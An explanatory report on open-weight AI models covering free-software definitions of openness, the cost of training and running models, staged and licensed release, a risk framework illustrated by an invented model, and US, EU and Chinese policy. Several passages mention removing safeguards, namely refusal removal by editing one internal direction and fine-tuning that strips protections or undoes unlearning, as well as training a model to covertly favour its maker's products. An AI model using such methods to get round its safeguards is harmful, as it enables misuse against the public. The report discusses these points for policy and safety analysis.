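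The effect of openness also depends on who gets the information. Bostrom expected openness about capabilities to make it easier for a government to take over a leading AI project, because officials would know when to act. A takeover would remove power from the company but might concentrate it in a president or prime minister, who could be planning a coup. Reporting only to the head of government may make such a coup easier. If companies also reported to legislators and independent experts, more people could object.

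They would also need the power to act on what they learned. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan calculates that the accord wouldn't slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. Even if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's example would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. A speed limit that covered every lab would reduce it far more, but officials could enforce one only if they knew what the labs were doing. Racing makes that knowledge harder to get. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing encourages the secrecy that stops the public from debating the risks.

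## Can free-software communities build capable AI of their own?

Free-software communities can run and adapt capable models, but they don't have the computing power to train a leading one from scratch. Universities, non-profits and governments have paid for most of the fully open models, which trail the best open-weight ones. Volunteers therefore depend on companies for the strongest models they use, and those companies could stop releasing weights. Volunteers also disagree about which models count as free.

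### Should a free model come with its data?

The Open Source Initiative approved its definition of open-source AI in October 2024, after consulting more than 100 people from 27 countries. A developer must provide the weights, the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes:

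| Type of data | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy and reshare it | Share it |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Say where to find it |
| Obtainable, perhaps for a fee | Say where to get it |
| Unshareable, such as patients' records | Describe it in detail |

The best argument for the last row comes from medicine. Suppose a hospital trains a model on scans from patients who agreed to that use but not to publication. Under the definition, the hospital can release the model as open source if it describes the scans well enough for another hospital to assemble a similar set from its own patients. If the Initiative required developers to release the data itself, open-source developers could train only on open data, a limit proprietary developers would not face.

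Copyright can also prevent communities from sharing training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out that EU law lets developers train on some copyrighted material without letting them redistribute it. Countries also differ about what is in the public domain, so a dataset that is legal to share in one country may be illegal to share in another.

Richard Stallman (2016) took the opposite view in a mailing-list message. He called the training program effectively a compiler, with the data as its source code and the model as the object code it produces. He regarded a model released without its training data as a compiled program released without its source.

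The Free Software Foundation (FSF) now says that a machine-learning application is free only if all its training data and the scripts for processing it respect the four freedoms. According to FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?*, the FSF would call a hospital's diagnostic model nonfree but might excuse its use, because diagnosing disease is vital to society. The software around the model would still have to be free, and users would need a reasonable way to retrain the model.

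In the medical case, the two organisations differ mainly over the label. The label still matters because the EU's AI Act has exemptions for open-source AI and some projects accept only free software.

Patient privacy is a much better reason to withhold training data for medical models than for chatbots. The data withheld by companies behind large language models is mostly web pages, books and machine-written examples, and competition explains some of that secrecy better than privacy does. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by FOSS Force, called the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI "terrible" because it allows secret training data.

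However, hardly anyone could meet the FSF's standard. Most web pages are under ordinary copyright, so even Olmo 3 and Apertus, whose makers publish their data, would probably fail. In 2025 the non-profit EleutherAI released the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its researchers used it to train two models with 7 billion weights each, which did about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size. This was a good result under such a strict rule, but those Llama models were already about two years old.

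A strict rule can also exclude people free software should help. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. They have good reasons for this restriction, but it is hard to reconcile with the freedom to redistribute the data.

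### Are weights source code?

The Open Source Initiative argues that training data isn't source code, because people who modify a model don't necessarily start from the data. Volunteers who studied existing systems for the Initiative ranked the code for training and data processing above the data. The Initiative also points out that even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run exactly, whereas a programmer can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel from its source.

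In a mailing-list message, *Re: Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, one Debian developer makes a good case that source code should let people see how a program was made as well as change it, and that nobody can tell from a model's weights what choices went into making it. The developer was particularly worried about tampering, such as a company training a model to praise its own products. Outsiders with the training data could look for the examples responsible, remove them and rebuild at least a small model, but with only the weights they would have a much harder reverse-engineering problem.

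The developer also thought it unethical to train language models on artists' work without permission. Publishing the training data wouldn't solve that problem, though it would let artists find out whether a company had used their work.

Some people doubt that weights are software. One member of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, compared weights to the icons in a program, which open-source licences have never required anyone to be able to rebuild (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026, *Open AI in the Wild*). LWN editor jzb seems right to distinguish a model, which people use to accomplish a task, from an audio file or a PDF, which is merely content (2025, *Back to basics*).

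Whether a model's weights are enough depends on the change someone wants to make. A volunteer can fine-tune the weights to make the model write better Basque, but may need the training data to remove a hidden bias. Free software is supposed to allow both changes, so releasing only the weights falls short of that standard. A description of the data helps only someone who can afford to collect similar data and train the model again.

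In 2026, the French consultancy inno3 proposed a compromise called *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses*, a short text that maintainers can attach to an existing copyleft licence. The note treats a model built into a program as part of that program, so anyone who distributes the program must provide what others need to retrain or replace the model. If they can't legally share the data, they must describe it well enough for others to assemble an equivalent. No court has tested this reading, and the note wouldn't apply to a model that the program only contacts through a public service.

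### What Debian decided

Debian, a Linux distribution on which many others build, settles disputes like this by a developer vote. In April 2025 Mo Zhou proposed that a model released without its original training data or program should not enter "main", the section of Debian's archive for free software. Eight developers seconded the proposal, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025). Others circulated rival drafts, including one stating that training data is not source code.

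Much of the opposition was practical, because volunteers would have to archive large amounts of training data. The K2 Team's 21.6 terabytes would fit on one large hard disk, but every organisation that mirrors Debian's archive would also need room for it and for the data behind every other model. Zhou withdrew the proposal in May before anyone voted.

In August 2026, Debian's developers voted on whether contributors may use AI, which is a separate question from whether free-software communities can build it. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) lists eight options, from a ban to acceptance with conditions. The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. It holds contributors responsible for whatever they submit and encourages, but doesn't require, them to disclose their use of AI. It beat the ban by 287 votes to 115.

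The vote didn't settle which models Debian should consider free, or whether contributors should prefer them. In the discussion before the vote, Lucas (2026), a Debian developer, saw some hope in open-weight coding models that contributors could run themselves or friendly organisations could host, but doubted that the resolution should treat these models differently from closed ones. After the vote, according to Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, one participant wanted the next discussion to separate local models from cloud services, because people have more control over what a local model learned from.

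The other two organisations have kept their positions. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that in April 2026 the FSF again listed complete training inputs among the things users need. The FSF also declared that licences forbidding harmful uses of a model are nonfree. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) stands by the 2024 definition and warns that people who download only weights inherit decisions they can't examine.

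### Fully open models and who pays for them

When Open Source Initiative volunteers tested models against its definition of open-source AI in 2024, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, but the far more popular Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. Fully open models have since become much larger.

| Model | Who paid | Training | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | Ai2, a non-profit that Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen started | About 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips | Weights, checkpoints, data, code |
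| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | Swiss public institutions | About 17 trillion tokens, on public supercomputers | Weights, checkpoints, data, code |
| K2-Horizon, about 379 billion | A state-backed university in Abu Dhabi | About 17 trillion tokens | Weights, checkpoints, code, data or programs to regenerate it |
| Marin, 8 billion | A Stanford-led project, with chips from Google | About 12.7 trillion tokens | Weights, data, code, a public record of the experiments |

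Marin works most like a free-software project. Its researchers describe each experiment in public before they run it, so outsiders can comment on the plan and later read about the failures. Its 8-billion-weight model, released in May 2025, beat Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size on 14 of 19 tests. A university project had caught up with a model that one of the world's largest companies had released ten months earlier.

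The gap is wider for large models. Training takes about six calculations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb, so the larger Apertus model took about 6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion calculations, or 7 × 10²⁴. California's strictest AI rules apply only to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶, about 14 times as many. The largest K2-Horizon model comes closest to the leaders, but it was 11 points behind Kimi K3 on the test of work with software tools.

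Ai2 puts the cost of training Olmo 3 at $2.75 million, which a large foundation could afford. But that figure leaves out the research beforehand, and Ai2 will have to pay again when the model is out of date.

### Why volunteers can share code but not a training run

A volunteer can write a ten-line fix for Linux on an old laptop, and Git can combine it with hundreds of other changes made the same week. Lee and colleagues cite Howison's earlier finding that open-source projects coordinate well when their products are cheap to run and distribute, two conditions that large models don't meet.

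Training is also much harder to divide up. Each step can adjust any of the model's weights, and the next step starts from the result. So chips inside a data centre constantly exchange updates over very fast connections. For a model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each, one full set of updates is 64 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 50 megabits a second would take almost three hours to send it, and a training run requires many thousands of exchanges.

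Researchers have found ways to exchange updates less often. In 2023, Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains separately for about 500 steps before sharing its updates, cutting the traffic by a factor of about 500. The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents.

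The largest attempt so far is Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet and released in March 2026. It has 72 billion weights, slightly more than the larger Apertus model, but was trained on only about 1.1 trillion tokens, roughly a fifteenth as many as Apertus. Its participants contributed data-centre chips, so the project resembled a cooperative of small computing companies more than thousands of people lending their gaming PCs. Open participation also means that the organisers have to detect contributors who send faulty or malicious updates.

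Distributed training has progressed from a laboratory demonstration to models of a useful size. But Prime Intellect, one of its pioneers, went back to a more ordinary method for INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025. It trained the model on 512 chips in one cluster and found it better to start from weights that the Chinese company Z.ai had published.

Volunteers can more easily share the work that comes after pre-training. A member of r/LocalLLaMA released a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but couldn't afford to make larger versions. Others donated computing power and produced versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights. Volunteers might also divide the work using the K2 Team's method of merging specialist copies of a model. One group could train a copy to write better Rust code while another trained a second copy in Basque law, and they could then try to merge the two. Both groups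 would need to start from the same finished model, which somebody would still have to pay to train.

### Running a model is easier than building one

Someone who downloads a model avoids the cost of training it but still needs enough memory to hold its weights. Moonshot reduces the memory Kimi K3 needs through quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. At about four and a half bits each, the weights still take up 1.56 terabytes, about 65 times the memory of a 24-gigabyte gaming card.

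According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to run, and a busy service needs several machines of that size. Renting the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would cost about $1.1 million a year at $2 an hour each, the rate implied by Ai2's estimate for Olmo 3, though newer chips cost more. That is roughly $1,100 a year for each of Debian's 1,045 developers, so a large non-profit could perhaps host K3 for free-software developers, as Lucas suggested, but very few of them could run it at home.

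Smaller models are much easier to run but weaker. On the index Mozilla used in September, the leading model scored about 63, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, and the best that fits on one data-centre chip scored 40. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, for example, needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a single B300 chip.

A model for a home computer has to be smaller still. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, with 27 billion weights, takes up about 15 gigabytes at the same four and a half bits each, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. On a newer version of the index, its score was less than half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's. The usual estimates that open models are a few months behind therefore apply to models people can rent, and people who only use their own computers are much further behind.

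Local use of AI models depends on free software. The programmer Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in March 2023, soon after Meta's first Llama model appeared, to run Llama on ordinary computers. Other volunteers have since adapted llama.cpp to many kinds of chips. vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, instead manages a server's memory so that many people can use the same model at once.

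Volunteers are much better placed to build these tools than to train models, because they can divide the work as free-software projects usually do and don't need a data centre. Lee and colleagues describe how updates to local tools kept breaking older model files. Users supported a more stable file format, GGUF, and one experienced member turned a copy of llama.cpp into a separate program, KoboldCpp, to give people a steadier version. The tools aren't tied to one company's models, so people can keep using them when they switch to another company's.

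### Why people use open models

Lee and colleagues analysed 134 popular discussions on r/LocalLLaMA from March 2023 to January 2025. Many members wanted a model that stayed the same, because updates to closed services had broken their work without warning. Others, including one who used a model in therapy and had to protect patients' privacy, didn't want to send private code or data to a company. Some wanted a model that would write horror or erotica.

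Members cited cost as a reason both for and against running models at home. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home used $20 of electricity, while the cheapest service would have charged $400. Another worked out that a new Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to match the cost of using OpenAI's models. Both could be right, since the first figure leaves out the price of the computer.

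Few of the forum's enthusiasts chose a model because its developer had published the data. A minority, whom Lee and colleagues call purists, cared about strict definitions. The pragmatists were grateful for any weights they could use. One called the source of a language model "economically useless", because hardly anyone could afford to retrain it. These views come from a single forum, and Debian developers might answer differently, but they help explain why companies can attract a large community without releasing a training recipe.

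Mozilla's 2026 survey of about 1,400 developers found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Fewer relied on open models in a finished product, at 51% compared with 63% for closed models. The most common obstacle was the cost of computing and infrastructure, which 27% named. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy. The report concludes that the problem is a lack of good tools and support, which organisations like Mozilla can help provide. The survey fits that explanation but can't rule out others, such as developers choosing closed models for the hardest jobs.

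### Lots of use, little revenue

The most widely quoted revenue figure comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model services. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) reports that closed models account for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue there. Closed models cost six times as much on average, and that alone explains why their share of revenue is higher than their share of use. If customers buy 80 units of closed models at $6 and 20 units of open ones at $1, they spend $480 on closed models and $20 on open ones, so closed models get 96% of the revenue.

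Mozilla's July summary combined figures from different periods when it said that open models had a third of use but only 4% of revenue. Business Standard (2026) dates the 4% to May–September 2025, when open models had about a fifth of use. At the same prices, a third of use would have earned them nearly 8% of revenue. Their use has since grown further, and in August 2026 eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, seven of them Chinese.

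OpenRouter handles only about 1% of worldwide spending on model services, and its customers have chosen a marketplace that makes switching easy. Its figures also exclude everything people run on their own computers. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, though the low prices are real.

Nagle, who advises the Linux Foundation, estimates that customers could save about $25 billion a year by choosing open models whenever these are cheaper and score at least as well on tests. The estimate leaves out the value of support contracts and of a customer's trust in a supplier. Open models earn a small share of revenue, and some of that goes to other companies that host the weights, not to the developers.

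### If companies stop releasing weights

Free-software communities can keep the models they have downloaded, fine-tune them, build better tools around them and give them a search engine for recent facts. They would still fall behind quickly if nobody released better models. By Mozilla's estimates, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could in September. If open models had stopped improving then, that ratio would rise to almost eight after a year.

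Developers are unlikely to all stop releasing weights, because they release them for different reasons and in different countries. But a few decisions to withhold weights could do a lot of damage. The Open Source Initiative reports that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads there. Alibaba, whose Qwen models many people fine-tune, has already kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed.

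A company's reasons for sharing a model can also disappear. One reason, according to *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, is to learn from what outside developers do with it. Once the company has attracted enough customers, it may care more about selling access.

Fully open models best protect free-software communities, because other people can retrain and extend them even if the original team stops working on them. But they don't make communities entirely independent, since even the K2 Team relied on designs from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

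### What public money could buy

Governments already fund some open AI development. In 2022, more than 1,000 researchers in the BigScience project released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. They trained it on a French public supercomputer with a computing grant worth about €3 million. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation promised Ai2 $75 million for open models for science, and Nvidia added $77 million. The European consortium OpenEuroLLM has a budget of about €37 million.

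These sums are a small fraction of the billions that a new frontier model costs, but they are more than enough to train a useful one. If spent only on training, the science foundation's $75 million would pay for 27 runs like Olmo 3's. Public money on this scale can support a fully open model that trails the frontier by a year or so. It can also pay for work that companies neglect, such as speech models for languages with few speakers and datasets that anyone may reuse.

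These projects need continued funding, though. BigScience was temporary, and newer models soon overtook its model, BLOOM. Publicly funded developers also need permanent staff, because experienced people can earn far more at the companies these developers are trying to match. A government that wants a lasting alternative would do better to promise a modest budget for ten years than to pay for one impressive model. It would also do well to require grant recipients to publish their data and training code where the law allows.

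Public money could also help people run models. A shared service for free-software maintainers would cost much less than training a new model, and it could switch to better models as they came out. The operator could publish the software it uses and promise to keep old versions available.

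## What lies between full release and secrecy, and what do governments require?

Developers can share a model only with selected people, only for certain purposes, or only after a delay. These arrangements give developers some control over misuse, but most deny users the freedoms of free software. Governments still leave much of this decision to developers. The European Union places duties on the makers of the largest open-weight models, and the United States leaves open models out of its voluntary reviews. China has proposed licensing exports of its strongest models, with an easier process for open-source releases.

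### Sharing part of a model

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes staged release, in which a developer first lets a small group send requests to a model, then opens a monitored service to everyone, and may eventually publish the weights. Before that last step, the developer can offer hosted fine-tuning, where customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Fine-tuning can make the model more useful to customers, including for harmful purposes, but the developer can monitor them and cut off their access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

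A simpler option is to release the weights after a delay. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks, and Axios reports that the company also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American labs publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. In return, antitrust law would let the labs cooperate against theft and distillation. The Institute concedes that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the labs' own business.

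Under structured access, the developer approves each user and keeps the weights, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. But safety researchers may need more than a model's answers. For example, they discovered by studying open weights that editing a single direction in a model's internal calculations could stop it from refusing requests. Thinking Machines therefore suggests letting vetted researchers look inside models that aren't ready for release.

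A developer can also publish the weights under a licence with conditions. GLM-5.3's licence closely follows the permissive MIT licence but adds a clause for companies that let others run or fine-tune models on their servers. Such a company must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over twelve months, according to Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (2026). Z.ai decides what the review covers. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the clause doesn't apply to a company that builds the model into a finished product or only passes requests on to another host.

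The review gives Z.ai a chance to ask a company the size of Amazon how it would detect abuse. But a criminal can rent GLM-5.3 from a smaller host, or download it and ignore the licence, so the clause offers little protection against misuse. The English text also doesn't define "affiliates", so an honest small host that a giant company partly owns can't be sure whether it needs a review.

Other Chinese developers near the frontier have become more restrictive too. MiniMax M3's licence forbids certain uses and requires large businesses to reach an agreement with the developer. Google and Meta, however, have switched to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence for their open models.

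Finally, a developer can publish its safety methods without releasing the model. Thinking Machines tested Inkling with a method OpenAI had published. It trained copies of the model to comply with harmful requests and found that they did no better on dangerous tasks than existing open-weight models. It also credits Anthropic, EleutherAI and AISI for research on filtering training data. But outsiders can't check how well such a method works on a model they can't access.

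| Arrangement | Who can run the model | Who can inspect the weights | Who can change it | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release, before the last stage | Invited users, then any customer | The developer and perhaps vetted researchers | Customers, if it offers hosted fine-tuning | Yes |
| Release after a delay | Anyone with the hardware, once the delay ends | Anyone, once the delay ends | Anyone, once the delay ends | Only before the release |
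| Structured access | Approved users | Approved researchers, if the terms allow it | Approved users, if the terms allow it | Yes |
| Licence with conditions (GLM-5.3) | Anyone, though the largest hosts must pass a review | Anyone | Anyone, with the same exception | It can refuse a large host permission but can't take back the file |
| Methods or safety results only | The developer | The developer | The developer | Others never had access to the model |

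Only delayed release can satisfy the four freedoms, and only once the weights are released under a suitable licence. With staged or structured access, users don't have a copy to share. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, has the plain MIT licence, so anyone may run, change and share it. The Free Software Foundation would still call it nonfree unless Z.ai also released the training data. The main GLM-5.3 fails even the Open Source Initiative's looser standard, because some companies need permission to use it.

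By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the main model about 94,000 times. But Flash has less than half as many weights and is easier to run, so the licence may have had little to do with its popularity.

### Taking a model through the framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse et al.), published by Z.ai and Concordia AI in November 2026, divides the decision to release a model into six stages. Suppose a developer has trained Heron, an invented model with 400 billion weights. Heron is no better at biology than existing open-weight models, but it is better than all of them at breaking into computer networks.

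During risk identification, the developer lists what could go wrong. For example, criminals might use Heron to break into companies, or a hospital might accidentally weaken Heron's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless records. The framework leaves the risk of people losing control of an AI out of this stage, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse.

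The developer sets two kinds of risk threshold: yellow lines for early warnings and red lines for unacceptable outcomes. To place them, it considers where people might use Heron, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. Potential attackers range from ordinary users to groups with as much money and expertise as an AI company. Ordinary users pose a risk because they can download a version that someone else has stripped of its safeguards.

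For the risk analysis, the developer attacks its own model, Heron. Heron completes 5 of 40 simulated break-ins with its safeguards in place and 14 after fine-tuning to remove them. The best open-weight model already available completes 8 after the same treatment. The developer should judge Heron by the 14, since attackers will use the version without safeguards. Comparing the 14 with the 8 gives a rough idea of the marginal risk.

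**Risk evaluation.** Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can release a green model in full, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. Heron has crossed a yellow line for hacking but no red line, so its developer is withholding the weights for now.

**Risk mitigation.** The developer can no longer filter Heron's training data, and safeguards added now might not last. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge. The developer therefore gives selected maintainers and security companies three months of access to find and repair flaws. It then repeats the tests on the updated software, and the stripped Heron completes only 6 of the 40 break-ins.

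Heron's targets have become harder to attack, though Heron itself is no weaker. The framework lets the developer take this into account, so the developer may now move Heron to the green zone and publish the weights. If the developer had also retrained Heron or given it new tools during those months, it would need to test the affected abilities again.

Under risk governance, the developer publishes its test results with the weights, gives users a way to report problems, and asks hosting sites to watch for dangerous modified versions.

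The framework's main weakness is in the evaluation. It sets no limit on the number of successful break-ins, and it relies on a "holistic judgment" of the four considerations instead of a pass mark for each. Developers would be judging their own products, and one could rate a score of 14 red while another rated it green. The framework recommends an outside audit for an open-weight model that exceeds the best closed ones, but Heron doesn't exceed them.

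Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test Inkling before releasing it, which guards against wishful thinking better than internal testing alone. But the company hasn't yet worked out what evidence should move a model to the next stage of release, or stop it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a tiered approach, and criticises treating openness as a goal in itself even when nobody has shown how to release a model safely.

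### The United States

American officials want more American open-weight models and less dependence on Chinese ones. In July 2026, AI companies feared that the government would try to reduce this dependence by restricting open weights. Their fear was reasonable because the government had just forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5.

On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against such restrictions in his first post on X. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The letter also argues that closed models aren't inherently safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon, the Linux Foundation and OpenAI, which joined after the first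 version.

Anthropic had not signed the letter by 27 July. The letter's point about hidden failures is good, but it doesn't answer Amodei's objection that developers can't withdraw open weights.

In August the White House showed companies its framework for reviewing advanced models before release. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a company can volunteer a closed model for a 30-day government review. During the review, the company limits its employees' access and logs who uses the model. The framework leaves out open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release.

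This exemption slightly favours openness, since only closed developers face a delay. But it is hard to justify on safety grounds, because review before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards. One practical defence is that many of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese and wouldn't volunteer for review anyway. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes limits on Chinese models as a separate dispute over access and government purchasing.

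*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies the framework might later cover open models. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the government might need to keep its tests secret but said there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Without the text, outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers or whether officials treat every company alike.

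In early September, Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill would promote American open models and discourage the use of Chinese ones by requiring regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, calls this a double standard. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but warnings based on a model's country of origin would indeed miss an equally risky American model.

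*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a November report on Chinese open-weight models by Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees. In August, 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, had built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

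The House chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, The Record reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They also want the government to build up American open models. Uren likes the second idea but finds the chairmen's report vague about security. The report warns that ordinary tests might miss problems in Chinese models, which is true of any AI system. DoorDash, one of the companies the chairmen examined, already treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

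The administration has also considered requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Such a rule might embarrass some companies into switching, but they would need an alternative. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the government should make safer American open-weight models a national priority.

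### The European Union

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing the technical documentation that other developers must keep for regulators and for companies building on their models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer must still publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

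The exemption doesn't apply to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. Apertus 1.5 is below this threshold, at about 7 × 10²⁴. The largest Chinese training runs exceeded it, at about 2 × 10²⁵, according to an Epoch AI estimate in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). An open-weight developer may struggle to report incidents that happen on other people's computers.

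A developer can also lose the exemption because of conditions in its licence. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses, so Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't qualify. GLM-5.3's security review may disqualify that model too.

People who fine-tune a model take on a developer's duties only if they change its abilities or risks significantly. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether they used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a third is nearly as much as the entire training of Apertus 1.5 took, so volunteers are unlikely to reach the threshold.

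The Act mildly encourages openness in smaller models but does little to encourage it at the frontier. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, who study the openness of AI models, warned in 2024 about "open-washing", in which companies call a model open but withhold important parts. The exemption adds to the incentive to do this, because it requires developers to publish the weights but not the data. The training summary only partly addresses this criticism, because it describes the data too broadly for anyone to rebuild a model from it.

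### China

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. Companies would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code and unpublished training techniques if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, but that four, including Kimi K3, had reached the size threshold.

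The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule, in which the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data". Chinese regulators define this as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. If they interpret that definition narrowly, the controls might cover few ordinary chatbots.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. That protects people who have downloaded Kimi K3, but it doesn't clearly cover a model that Moonshot has yet to publish. The commerce ministry promises automatic licences for exports involving open-source development, letting a company proceed once it has registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese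 models through websites and apps without an export licence.

If officials approve every open release automatically, the rules will change little. But registration gives them notice before the weights come out and a chance to object. A Chinese company could avoid this review by keeping its model closed and selling access online, so the draft gives companies a slight incentive to close their strongest models. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk thinks the ministry also wants to protect valuable technology, especially through the controls on frontier models and chip designs.

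In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) expected something like this. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, they saw the government moving towards three tiers, in which developers could release basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models and would keep the most sensitive ones inside China. They also say the government might not want to close many models, since open weights give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for.

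There are reasons to doubt that a crackdown will come. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that people had been predicting one since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, yet the releases continued. The draft may even speed up some releases, since a company that publishes a large model before the final rules arrive can rely on the exemption for public technology. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the temporary registration system began.

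The public consultation ended on 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The 2-trillion-weight limit will apply to more models as they grow. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, and under the draft it would have to register before publishing them, even if it wanted to release them for free.
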